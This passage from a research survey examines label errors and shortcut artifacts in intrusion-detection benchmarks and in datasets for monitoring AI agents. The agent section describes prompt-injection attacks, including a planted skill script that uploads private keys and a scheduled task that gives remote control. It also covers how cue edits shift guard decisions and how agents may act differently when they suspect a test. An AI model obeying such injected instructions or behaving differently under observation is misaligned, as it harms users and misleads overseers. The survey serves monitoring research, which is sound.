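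Guerra and colleagues leave these processes unscored because DARPA's reports describe the attacks only in outline, so it is often unclear whether a peripheral process was part of an attack. In the example, the scanner is the attacker's tool, but a detector gets no credit for finding it because the scan failed and contributed nothing to the theft. The E3 labels can leave out failed exploits and reconnaissance in the same way.

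The label for Nginx is also too broad because it covers everything the process did, and the server may have sent pages to thousands of ordinary visitors on the same day. REAPr has labels for individual events in CADETS, FiveDirections and THEIA, but not in TRACE, so Guerra and colleagues used process labels throughout.

Both traces depend on knowing when data moved. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processes and two files. Process 1 writes to file A and then reads file B, and process 2 later reads file A. Nothing from file B can have reached process 2, because process 1 wrote to file A before it read file B.

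The commercial security software that many companies use would not show this. It records that process 1 opened both files, but not when the process read or wrote them, or when it stopped doing so. A cautious analyst must therefore assume that data could have flowed from file B to process 2 at any time until process 1 ended. The problem is worse on Windows because its system services exchange messages with almost everything. One instance of svchost.exe, a service program, was connected to more than 1,900 processes.

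Liu and colleagues traced one attack campaign across several machines. The attack graph had 33 nodes on a Linux server and 3,173 on a Windows server. They made the Windows graphs 91% to 98% smaller with rules such as ignoring 80 system services and merging similar files. The REAPr labels for ATLASv2 rely on similar rules, so they are reproducible but reflect choices about which connections to ignore.

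### 12,852 attack nodes or 46

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. They scored the alarms that published detectors had raised on CADETS against two lists of attack nodes. One list came with ThreaTrace, a graph-based detector, and has 12,852 targets among the 357,173 nodes that the detector scored. The other came with Orthrus and has 46.

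MAGIC's precision was 0.944 with the ThreaTrace labels but 0.0006 with the Orthrus labels, under which 8 of its 13,575 alarms were correct. With that many alarms, its precision could not have exceeded 0.0034 even if it had found all 46 targets.

Most of this 1,600-fold drop has nothing to do with MAGIC. Moon and colleagues separated the two causes by calculating

lift = precision / share of nodes that are targets

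which compares a detector's alarms with alarms raised at random. The share of targets is 3.6% in one list and 0.013% in the other, a 280-fold difference. MAGIC's lift fell from 26 to 4.6, or 5.7-fold, and 280 × 5.7 is about 1,600. MAGIC therefore did better than chance under both lists, though much less so under the shorter one.

Neither list is clearly correct. The ThreaTrace list has no times, campaign names or record of how anyone checked it. Moon and colleagues do not judge which list is right, and they could not tell whether the ThreaTrace list is so long because it includes the attackers' actions, harmless objects near them, or both.

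### Credit for the neighbours

ThreaTrace and FLASH also use a more generous scoring rule, neighbourhood credit. A missed attack node counts as found if a detected node lies within two steps of it in the graph. A false alarm within two steps of any attack node is not counted.

| Labels | Precision, exact matches only | Precision with neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 7 / 994 = 0.007 | 12,847 / 13,690 = 0.938 |
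| Orthrus | 9 / 994 = 0.009 | 26 / 704 = 0.037 |

All four results come from the same 994 ThreaTrace alarms. With its own labels, only seven of the alarms were on attack nodes. Neighbourhood credit counted another 12,840 attack nodes as detected, although they had raised no alarm, and removed 144 of the 987 false alarms, leaving 843. The denominator of precision is therefore 12,847 + 843 = 13,690, nearly fourteen times the number of alarms an analyst would have received.

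Without the credit, ThreaTrace did worse than chance on its own labels, where 994 nodes picked at random would have included about 36 on the list. On the Orthrus labels it did about 70 times better than chance, hitting nine of the 46 targets when a random pick would most likely have hit none. The order of the two detectors also depends on the labels, since by exact matching MAGIC has much higher precision than ThreaTrace on the ThreaTrace list but lower precision on the Orthrus list.

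An alarm next to an attack can be useful, because an analyst who investigates it will also look at what surrounds it. This is a reasonable case for neighbourhood credit, but the credit only helps if alarms lie closer to attacks than other nodes do. Moon and colleagues checked this for the false alarms of Velox, comparing each with 20 normal nodes of the same type and a similar number of connections. On CADETS, 79% of the false alarms were within two steps of an attack node, compared with 82% of the comparison nodes. On THEIA, the figures were 85% for the false alarms and 71% for the comparison nodes. Nodes near an attack are evidently so common in these graphs that an alarm's closeness to one means little.

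### Choosing a model with the answers in hand

Test labels can also inflate a score when researchers use them to select or tune a detector. A neural network changes as it trains, so researchers save copies, called checkpoints, and later choose which one to report. Moon and colleagues read the released code and found that Orthrus and Velox used the checkpoint with the best result on the test data. ThreaTrace used test labels to decide which models to keep, and MAGIC used them to set its alarm threshold.

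To measure the effect, they trained 40 models for each of four combinations of detector and dataset, and saved seven checkpoints per model. The table shows the average Attack Detection Precision (ADP), which requires only one detection per attack.

| Dataset and detector | Each model's best checkpoint on the test data | Checkpoint that was best for the other 39 models | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
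| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Taking the last checkpoint, which requires no labels, lowered ADP by 0.16 to 0.33. Training for too long explains little of this drop, because a checkpoint that suited the other 39 models did hardly better than the last one (middle column). The high scores came mainly from picking whichever checkpoint happened to do well for each model.

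Orthrus still scored higher on CADETS and Velox on THEIA, even though their scores fell. These drops were unusually large. The median drop across 30 combinations of detector, settings and dataset was only 0.032, probably because many of the detectors scored close to zero to begin with.

MAGIC's code also removes events from the training data if they involve a node on the attack list. Guerra and colleagues avoided doing this because a process that an attacker later takes over may have run normally for days. If a researcher deletes those earlier events, the process looks new when the test begins, and an anomaly detector will flag it for being unfamiliar. The labels then create an artifact in the inputs, and a more complete list of attack nodes would make the problem worse.

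### New labels and repaired events in OpTC

Majorczyk and colleagues tested both kinds of correction on OpTC. They scored detectors on three computers, one from each attack scenario, against three sets of labels: their own, the set that came with FLASH, and the set Nikulshin and Talhi published in 2024. The table gives the results for FLASH.

| Computer | FLASH's labels: precision / recall | Nikulshin and Talhi | Majorczyk and colleagues |
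|---|---|---|---|
| 051 | 0.14 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| 201 | 0.13 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| 501 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.72 |

On computer 051, FLASH went from a detector that finds most of the attack among many false alarms to one that is almost always right but misses three quarters of it. If its alarms were the same each time and counted only by exact match, the new labels must mark about 24 times as many targets as the old ones:

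(0.99 / 0.14) × (0.85 / 0.25) ≈ 24

More careful labelling can therefore increase or reduce the number of attack nodes. Orthrus's list for CADETS is far shorter than the previous one, but the new list for this computer appears to be far longer.

FLASH scored almost identically on the two newer sets of labels, which Majorczyk and colleagues take as a sign of strong consensus. Results from a third detector, a graph autoencoder, cast some doubt on that consensus. Its precision on computer 201 was 0.46 with Nikulshin and Talhi's labels and 0.14 with the other set, and on computer 501 it was 0.23 and 0.43 respectively. The two sets must differ on nodes that affect this detector's precision, even if they hardly affect FLASH's scores. Nikulshin and Talhi do not guarantee that their labels are correct.

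The team also repaired events that the log had attached to the wrong process, like the second ending of conhost.exe. These errors affected 8.6 million processes (40% of the total) and 4.22% of events. Three rounds of correction took a month of computing and barely changed the scores. FLASH's recall rose from 0.72 to 0.78 on computer 501, the autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.19 on computer 201, and most other figures changed by a few hundredths or not at all.

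The test does not show that the errors are harmless. The repair removed 63% of the faulty events, but 28% of processes still had at least one, and the test covered only three detectors. A misplaced event would presumably do more harm to an investigator following an attack from one process to the next than to a detector that averages over thousands of events. Majorczyk and colleagues say that the consistent structure of the corrected version makes it easier for security experts to analyse a detector's results.

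### Attacks missing from the Orthrus labels

The Orthrus labels also have gaps. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared them with DARPA's reports and with REAPr, and found that the labels omitted several documented attack campaigns. One was a phishing e-mail with a malicious attachment in the E3 recording of THEIA. Yang and colleagues searched the logs by time, file name, command line and cause, had several people check the results, and added 21 malicious nodes: 11 in THEIA, 8 in the E3 recording of ClearScope and 2 in its E5 recording.

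Even twenty-one nodes matter, because the Orthrus list has only 118 targets among the THEIA nodes that Moon and colleagues scored. A missing campaign affects ADP most, because ADP counts campaigns. Under the original labels, a detector that finds the phishing attack gets no credit, and its alerts count as false alarms.

Yang and colleagues only added nodes and did not look for harmless ones to remove. They also defend the labels by noting that several detectors flagged many of the new nodes. This is weak support, because these detectors flag anything unusual, whether or not it is malicious. The reports and logs are better evidence. Yang and colleagues' own detector outperformed the others under both the original and the extended labels, with only minor differences in the scores.

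### What correct labels leave in place

The argument that better labels cannot fix artifacts in the inputs has two premises:

1. Correcting a label changes whether the benchmark counts an event as an attack, and leaves the event's other fields alone.
2. Some artifacts link those fields to the attacks themselves, because of how the team staged them.

If both are true, the link remains even when every label is correct, and a detector can still separate attacks from normal activity without recognising any attack.

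The first premise is true by definition when a team only relabels records, but some methods also drop them. Processes that REAPr labels as contaminated don't count in the score, so an artifact that occurs mainly in those processes has less influence on the score. Dropping records can also introduce an artifact, as happened in MAGIC's training data.

The second premise does not apply to every artifact. When a team labels everything from one address during one hour as an attack, some of the shortcut comes from the labelling rule, and correct labels remove that part. Shortcuts enter a benchmark in four ways, and relabelling corrects only this one. Relabelling does not change which machine launched the attacks, when the team recorded them or how repetitive the background activity was.

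Correcting labels can even raise a shortcut's score. Take the invented dataset with 1,000 normal records from machine A and 100 attack records from machine B, and suppose 20 of the attack records are wrongly labelled normal. The rule "raise an alarm if the source is B" flags all 100 attack records, but only 80 are labelled as attacks, so its precision is 0.80. Correcting the 20 labels raises its precision to 1, but the rule is still just as useless on another network.

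Real datasets support the second premise. The one-byte detector of 2003 did well on the DARPA recordings for reasons that correcting the labels would not have changed. Liu and colleagues traced inflated scores on the newer DARPA data to repetitive background activity and conspicuous attacks, both properties of the logs.

The program-name allowlist's success is more ambiguous evidence, since a new name can be a real sign of attack. But Guerra and colleagues scored it with REAPr's careful labels, and this very simple rule still beat neural networks.

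Moon and colleagues found a clearer case of a score that depended on something unintended, although the fault was in a detector's code. Velox is supposed to read only the fixed attributes of each node, such as its type or name. Suppose a node has the features x, sends at least one event in a batch and receives d events. The code should pass on x, but a programming error makes it pass on

(x + d · x) / d = (1 + 1/d) · x

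A node that receives one event gets 2x, and one that receives two gets 1.5x, which gives the model information about how many events each node receives. Moon and colleagues gave Velox only the type of each node and trained it five times with the error and five times without, from identical starting points. Without the error, average ADP fell from 0.220 to 0.0013 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA.

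Nearly the whole score had come from an unintended input, and the Orthrus labels were the same throughout. How busy a node is may be a legitimate sign of attack, so the input isn't necessarily a shortcut feature. With names and other text as features, correcting the error lowered ADP on CADETS by 0.376 and made no clear difference on THEIA. Velox therefore remains competitive in some settings, but its success is no longer good evidence that a detector can ignore the graph.

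A team has to change how it records the inputs to remove artifacts from them. Liu's group did this for Carbanak v2, the dataset behind its Windows graphs. Four graduate students used the monitored computers as their main workstations for three weeks and kept working while a fifth student attacked the machines. The background activity therefore came from people doing their own work, but only four of them, all in one research group.

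### Whether finer labels make artifacts easier to find

Finer labels still help somewhat, because nobody can remove an artifact without first finding it, and precise labels make the search easier. In the example with 20 wrong labels, the errors weaken the link between machine B and attacks, so a ranking of suspicious fields might place the source field lower than it should. With correct labels, the link is perfect and hard to overlook.

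Labels for single events also allow a fairer test of detectors. When an attacker takes over Nginx, the server's log contains malicious and ordinary events from the same program, computer and day. A researcher can test whether a detector tells these events apart when none of those three features can help it. REAPr's event labels would allow this test on three of the E3 datasets, but Guerra and colleagues note that someone would first have to match each detector's output to individual events.

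Technique labels provide another way to check for shortcut features. Scanning a network, guessing a password and stealing a file have little in common technically. If one field identifies all three as attacks, it more likely reflects the attacker's machine or the recording session than anything the attacker did. In the 1999 data, the suspicious time-to-live values appeared in seven otherwise unrelated attacks, which revealed that the values were an artifact.

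There may be too few examples to group attacks by technique. FiveDirections has 26 attack processes in its test data, so each group would have a handful. UWF-ZeekData22, a network dataset with ATT&CK labels, has many records, but 99.97% of its activity is reconnaissance.

The labels can also depend on the fields a researcher wants to check. If a team finds attack processes by searching for known names, names will predict the labels well, whether or not they would identify an attack elsewhere. Labels made by following process trees have the same problem with parent-child links.

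Finally, labels can expose an artifact only if the recording includes attacks without the artifact or ordinary activity with it. If every attack came from machine B and nobody else used it, "came from machine B" and "was an attack" describe the same events, and even a perfect label on every log entry can't separate them. Finding out which one a detector has learned would require running the attack from another machine or having people do ordinary work on machine B. The 2026 dataset with technique labels recorded its attacks and its simulated ordinary use in separate sessions, so anything in the logs that identifies the session could cause the same problem.

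## 2025 and 2026: recorded traces of AI agents used in safety evaluation

The datasets discussed so far test tools that look for human attackers. A newer group tests whether a monitor can tell when an AI agent is doing harm, either because its user asked for it or because someone hid instructions in a file, web page or tool the agent used. Teams usually stage the agent runs in these datasets too, and very simple cues often predict the labels. Only one audit described here edited the cues, and its edits clearly changed one monitor's decisions but had little effect on the others.

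### Two records of the same run

Agent programs usually log a trajectory, which Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentSpy* as a sequence of thoughts, actions and results. An action might be a shell command or a call to another tool. The operating system can record the same run as system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to start a program, open a file or connect to another computer.

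Bühler and colleagues give an example in which the two records differ. An agent checks a list of citations using a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. An attacker has added an instruction to first run a script called sync_cache.sh, which uploads the user's private login keys and then runs the check the user expected.

| Trajectory | System calls |
|---|---|
| The agent ran sync_cache.sh, which finished successfully | The script started |
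| | The program curl opened the private key file id_rsa |
| | curl connected to drop.example.net |

The trajectory leaves out whatever a script does after the agent starts it because its smallest unit is one action, not because anyone has falsified it. Harmless runs have the same gap. In one, a single block of code in the trajectory connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications. Some model providers also return the agent's reasoning in encrypted form, so the trajectory doesn't include it.

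The records can also differ because an action takes effect after the agent has stopped. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged an attack in which the agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later, the computer's scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control. The trajectory shows the agent setting up the task but not the later connection. A system recorder that follows only the agent and the programs it started also misses the connection, because the scheduler started the script. A recorder that covers the whole computer captures the connection but not the request that led to it.

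Bao and colleagues' tool labels each exchange with the language model and attaches the label to the files that the agent then writes. A process that later opens one of these files inherits the label, which connects the process to the exchange.

System calls also lack the context needed to judge an action. Scheduling a task is harmless if the user asked for it, but only the trajectory contains the request. A good label for an agent run may therefore need the trajectory to establish what the user authorised and the system calls to establish what happened.

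### Three tests for a suspicious cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, audited datasets for testing guards. A guard is a program, often a language model, that reads an agent's next action and allows or blocks it. They test a suspicious cue, such as a tag or a tool name, at three levels:

1. **Label predictability.** Can a crude rule that reads only the cue predict the dataset's labels?
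2. **Observational association.** Does the guard block more often when the cue is present?
3. **Paired decision sensitivity.** Does the guard's decision change when someone edits the cue and leaves the rest of the step alone?

Some guards give different answers to the same input, so the third test requires several calls for each version. The effect of an edit is the average, over all steps, of

P(block | edited step) − P(block | original step)

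If a guard blocks the original in one call out of three and the edited version in all three, the difference for that step is 2/3.

A cue can predict the labels perfectly even if the guard ignores it, and a guard can block more often when a cue is present because of something else in the same steps. Neither pattern shows that the guard uses the cue. Editing the cue in a trace tests this on the existing guard, whereas feature ablation with retraining changes the guard.

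### How well crude rules predict the labels

Most of the audit concerns two sets of recorded steps from TS-Bench, a benchmark for guards. AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks in four domains, including banking. Its attacks hide instructions in material the agent reads. AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps, 525 of them unsafe, from 197 interactions. Its harmful interactions begin with a harmful request from the user.

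| Dataset | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo-Traj | Unsafe if the history contains a certain tag | F1 0.687, recall 100%, false-positive rate 37% |
| AgentDojo-Traj | The same tag, and a tool name that starts with one of 11 verbs such as "send" or "delete" | F1 0.802, recall 97%, false-positive rate about 18% |
| AgentDojo-Traj | The usual label for this tool name, tested on new interactions | F1 0.901 |
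| AgentDojo-Traj | The same rule, tested on a new domain | F1 0.495 |
| AgentHarm-Traj | Call every step unsafe | F1 0.836 |
| AgentHarm-Traj | Read which part of the source data the step came from | Correct for all 731 steps |

The tag is a pair of markers containing the word "INFORMATION", which AgentDojo's attack templates put around the hidden instructions. It appears in the history of every unsafe step, but also in the history of 321 safe steps, where the agent's next action was harmless.

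The tool-name rule is as simple as an allowlist of program names, and it works because 40 of the 51 tools always have the same label. Keeping each interaction entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data did not expose the rule's weakness, because the same tools appear in many interactions, but testing on a new domain did. In that domain, 1,009 of the 1,220 steps used a tool absent from the training data. The rule labelled all of these steps safe, including 209 that were unsafe. It did no better on the 211 steps with familiar tools, labelling 201 of them unsafe, including 64 of the 68 safe ones.

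In AgentHarm-Traj, harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and benign ones 1.65, so length should also predict the label fairly well. Demirkiran and Ernstberger showed how length affects a score, though they did not test it as a rule for predicting the label. TS-Guard, the guard released with the benchmark, has an F1 of 0.902 when every step counts equally and 0.719 when every interaction does. F1 falls mainly because 72% of the steps are unsafe but only 37% of the interactions are harmful. Balanced accuracy, the average of the guard's accuracy on unsafe and safe steps, rises from 0.754 to 0.776, so the guard is no worse at telling safe from unsafe when interactions count equally.

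The source file's name reflects how the dataset was assembled, but it is not a proven shortcut, because a guard may never receive it. A less obvious trace of the assembly is that some steps share an identification number in 57 of the 72 harmful interactions and in none of the benign ones. A model could learn this difference if its input included the numbers.

The audit also covered LinuxArena, where attack runs tended to have shorter shell commands than honest ones.

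TS-Guard seems to use more than tool names. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of AgentHarm steps in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments, but some steps were unsafe and others safe. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.922 for the unsafe steps and 0.413 for the safe ones. The unsafe steps scored higher than the safe ones in 11 groups and the same in the other five. The guard must have used something in the context, but the comparison doesn't show what.

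### What editing the cues changed

Demirkiran and Ernstberger then measured how often seven guards blocked safe AgentDojo steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, blocked 239 of the 321 safe steps with the tag and only 2 of the 547 without it, a difference of 74 percentage points. For the other six guards, the difference was between 4 and 10 points. Steps with the tag also contain the hidden instructions, so a guard may have been responding to those.

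To find out, they chose 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe, and made four edited versions of each. They ran Haiku three times on every original and edited step, for 960 calls in all, and mixed the versions together so that drift over time would not be mistaken for an effect of the edits. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version. The figures below for safe steps are calculated from the changes they report.

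| Version | Safe steps blocked | Accuracy on all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% | 73.4% |
| Tag renamed "untrusted external content" | 36.5% | 81.8% |
| Tool name replaced by a meaningless code | 76.0% | 62.0% |
| Both edits | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| Only the spacing changed | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The same guard's measured accuracy is therefore 62% or 82%, depending on how two details of each step are written. The spacing edit served as a placebo. After subtracting its effect, the effects of the two single edits remain clearly different from zero, but they come from few steps. Renaming the tag reduced blocking on six steps and increased it on none, while replacing the tool names increased it on nine and reduced it on two.

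Renaming the tag changed the rate at which Haiku blocked safe steps by about 17 points, far less than the 74-point difference between steps with and without the tag. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the edit left the hidden instructions in place and the new tag still marked them as external. Even so, the tag's effect is probably smaller than 74 points.

The other guards did not show these effects. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, renaming the tag did not change the average over all 64 steps, and replacing the tool names and changing the spacing each raised blocking by one point. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on 3 of 64 steps with a renamed tag and 3 of 63 with a replaced tool name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger picked Haiku because it had the strongest association with the tag, so it was not a typical choice.

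The researchers explicitly decline to call the benchmarks "broken". A guard can tell from the tag that text came from outside, which is relevant to whether an agent should follow it. The edits may also have changed the meaning of a step, since the new tag is a plainer warning than the old one and a tool with an unreadable name is a reasonable cause for caution. No human judges checked whether the edited steps still deserved their labels.

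This caution is right for the guards, because the experiment can't fully separate a guard that reacts to outside instructions, as it should, from one that depends on the word "INFORMATION". The second kind would fail against an attacker who didn't use that tag. The result for tool names is more damaging to the dataset. If a table of tool names reaches an F1 of 0.901, a guard's F1 of 0.9 on the same steps is little evidence that the guard understands them.

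### Paired records in the ACE corpus

The guards in that audit read only the agent's side of the record. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much system calls add. Its corpus, ACE, contains 4,047 sessions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 worked inside a fresh container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. Each session has a transcript, a list of available tools and a log of system calls.

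"Paired" here means that the system calls and the transcript come from the same session. A detector that reads the system calls and one that reads the transcript are therefore tested on the same attacks and the same agent behaviour, so a difference between their scores can't be due to one having easier sessions.

King and colleagues also matched benign sessions to attacks by host, meaning the tool server or built-in tool used. In the harder of their two tests, they held out one family of attacks at a time, together with the benign sessions from the same hosts. A detector then can't succeed merely by recognising a tool server that appears only in attacks, which limits the use of source identity as a shortcut.

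The table gives the AUC for attack families absent from the training data. Each row is the representative of one type of detector.

| Detector | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (neural network for tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B (language model given examples) | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language model trained on ACE) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

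Combining the evidence gave the best result for seven of the ten detectors tested, and for all ten when every attack family also appeared in the training data. XGBoost reached 0.988 in the second case.

Transcripts and system calls help detect different attacks. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log, the average AUC in the easier test was 0.586 with the transcript and 0.976 with system calls. For misleading text planted in a reference document, it was 0.906 with the transcript and 0.703 with system calls, because that attack mostly changes what the agent writes.

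The median attack session starts seven programs and contacts 11 outside addresses, the same as the median benign session. At the 99th percentile, however, attack sessions start 23,453 programs and benign sessions 63, probably because some attacks deliberately exhaust the computer's resources.

### Labels that read the same system calls

King and colleagues labelled a session malicious only if they had planted an attack in it and the recording matched a rule written for that attack. For example, a match could be a program opening a credential file and then sending data to a fake collection point. This improves on TON_IoT, whose labels depend on when the attackers were active. The method produced 1,358 malicious sessions. The 1,002 sessions in which the agent never used the tampered material count as negatives. King and colleagues dropped another 396 in which the agent used the material but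 the expected sign was missing.

The rules favour detectors that read system calls, however. Of the 141 attack designs, 70 have rules that use only system calls, and 57 have rules that use the transcript or tool list at least partly. The other 14 leave no sign in either record. An attack often enters the test only because its system-call log contains a certain pattern, and the detector then has to find evidence of the attack in the same log.

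King and colleagues made two checks on whether the labelling rule could explain these results. They first added the sessions with missing signs to the malicious class, which changed the AUC of their trained detectors by between −0.045 and +0.010. They then kept only the 239 malicious sessions whose main sign was in the transcript or tool list, or in both records. In the harder test, system calls kept their lead for the two neural networks for tables and for the three language models trained on ACE, where it grew from about 0.2 to about 0.4. In the easier test, the two decision-tree methods had done better with system calls but now did better with the transcript and tool list. The labelling rule doesn't seem to explain the lead in the harder test, though some of the 239 sessions also had a sign in the system calls. It may explain part of the decision trees' lead in the easier test.

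### Measured artifacts in ACE

For safety, the staged attacks send stolen data to internet addresses reserved for documentation. A rule that looks for these addresses flags no benign sessions, but only 2.7% of malicious ones. The addresses are a clear shortcut, since a real attacker would send the data to different ones.

The strongest detector, Llama, depended more broadly on literal names. It received a summary of the system calls that listed every address contacted and every file used in /tmp, the folder for temporary files. King and colleagues replaced most of these names with neutral placeholders and kept the counts.

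| Training data | Test data | Llama's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | Original names | 0.922 |
| Original names | Placeholders | 0.620 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 0.759 |

After retraining, Llama scored about the same as XGBoost, which reached 0.750 using only counts. Llama's large lead had depended on the names. Some of the loss came from hiding real evidence, because an unfamiliar destination or an oddly named file can be a sign of theft. King and colleagues hid addresses and file names together, so the test can't show which mattered more.

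A third artifact came from the agent program. To test whether the detectors worked with another agent, King and colleagues recorded 592 sessions with a different language model in a small program of their own. TabPFN's average AUC on these sessions was 0.662, while XGBoost, Llama and Qwen reached 0.842, 0.849 and 0.998. The researchers traced TabPFN's low score to one feature, the number of files used in /tmp. The original agent program wrote its own working files there in every session, so the count partly reflected the program itself, and it was zero in 57% of the new sessions.

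The network setup may be another problem, but nobody has measured its effect. A local server intercepted all outside traffic and accepted every connection, so attacks on the reserved addresses appeared to succeed. The same attempts would produce different system calls on a normal network.

King and colleagues also applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used security tool for Linux servers. Every session set off at least one rule, so the presence of an alert could not distinguish between sessions. The rules flag starting a shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, and the agent program does both routinely.

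### Four other ways to produce the runs

Other teams obtain harmful and harmless runs quite differently:

- **Skill-Inject.** This benchmark plants malicious instructions in skills. Bühler and colleagues ran five of its attacks five times each, and ran the same tasks as often with the instruction removed. The malicious script stayed in the folder both times.
- **OpenAgentSafety.** This is a set of simulated workplace tasks with published runs. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used runs by four language models. They kept only those where a program that checked the final state and a language model that read the trajectory agreed on the label. This left 303 runs of 145 tasks.
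- **Nemotron-AIQ.** Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, released 10,796 traces of one NVIDIA research assistant. Most are attack runs, with and without defences. Each part of the dataset also has 200 benign runs, which together make up less than a tenth of the total.
- **TraceAegis-Bench.** Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, made tool-call traces for a health-care agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each. (This is Jiahao Liu, a different researcher from the Lius mentioned earlier.) The abnormal traces break either the usual order of the calls or their logic, for example by sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department.

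The shortcuts below are possible ones that follow from these designs, not ones that anybody has measured.

Skill-Inject controls for source identity best. The agent, the task and even the malicious script are the same in both versions, so the script's presence does not help a detector tell them apart. In the OpenAgentSafety runs, one of the four models may have caused harm more often than the others. If so, a monitor could learn to recognise that model's style. Zhang and colleagues put different tasks in the development and test data, which prevents a monitor from memorising a task but not from recognising a model. All the Nemotron-AIQ traces come from one assistant, which rules out this shortcut but provides little evidence about other agents.

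Recording time can act as a shortcut feature if a team collected attacks and ordinary runs in separate batches. The Nemotron-AIQ files contain full telemetry, which normally includes timestamps, so anyone training a detector on them should first check whether the dates separate attacks from ordinary runs.

Background activity is most likely to be too regular in Nemotron-AIQ and TraceAegis-Bench, where one or two agents follow set workflows. If the health-care agent nearly always looks up symptoms before it chooses a department, any other order looks abnormal. On a working system, a harmless software update could also change the order.

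The labelling rule raises a different issue in each dataset. In Skill-Inject, the benchmark writes a particular file whenever the malicious script runs. This makes labelling easy, but a detector trained on the system calls could learn to look for that file. Bühler and colleagues' detector, which uses fixed rules, apparently did not benefit from the file. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules caught 14 of them without a false alarm. The four they missed were all backdoor attacks, which should also have produced the file, so the file alone evidently did not set off an alarm.

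Zhang and colleagues' agreement rule makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because it removes the runs on which the two judges disagreed. The team also dropped runs in which the agent attempted something harmful but did not finish. A monitor in real use would have to deal with both kinds of run. One of the judges, like the monitor, was a language model reading the trajectory, so the two may share some errors.

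A trace in Nemotron-AIQ could count as harmful either because someone attacked the agent or because the attack worked. Many of the attacks ran against defences, so a detector trained on data that labels every attacked trace as harmful might learn to recognise attempts that did no harm.

The labels in TraceAegis-Bench closely match what one detector checks. Liu and colleagues define an abnormal trace as one that breaks the order or logic of the calls, and their detector checks the order and then the logic. Its F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 show that it finds such violations in these traces, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect harm that follows the usual steps. Liu and colleagues also report that the detector found attacks staged by a company's own security testers, which is better evidence because those attacks did not come from the benchmark.

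### When the agent recognises the test

The scripts that produced Lincoln Laboratory's background traffic and attacks in 1999 ran the same way whether or not anyone was testing a detector. Some malware in the sandbox studies stopped early when it detected a sandbox, but someone had to program that check in advance. An AI agent may infer from its task and surroundings that it is being tested, even if no one programmed it to check. Details such as fake credentials and documentation-only addresses could lead it to that conclusion. Models sometimes write during an evaluation that they suspect a test, but such a remark alone doesn't show that the suspicion changes how they act.

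If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, relabelling cannot fix the resulting fault in the dataset. Suppose an agent would follow a hidden instruction in 20 of 100 ordinary sessions but does so in only 2 of 100 recorded ones because it suspects a test. Every label could be correct, but the recordings would still understate how often the agent does harm. They would also lack most of the cases a monitor needs to learn from, and the two that remain may be unusual, perhaps because the instruction was especially well hidden.

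An agent's recognition that it is being tested could also create an ordinary shortcut. If the agent writes "this may be a test" mainly when it meets a planted attack, a monitor that reads the trajectory can use the remark to predict the label. The monitor would lose this cue wherever the agent had no such suspicion.

ACE shows how hard it is to tell from a recording whether recognising a test affected an agent's behaviour. Three of its 17 attack set-ups produced no successful attacks, which King and colleagues attribute to the agent refusing. The agent may have refused because the request was harmful or because the scenario looked staged, and the recorded behaviour could be the same in both cases.
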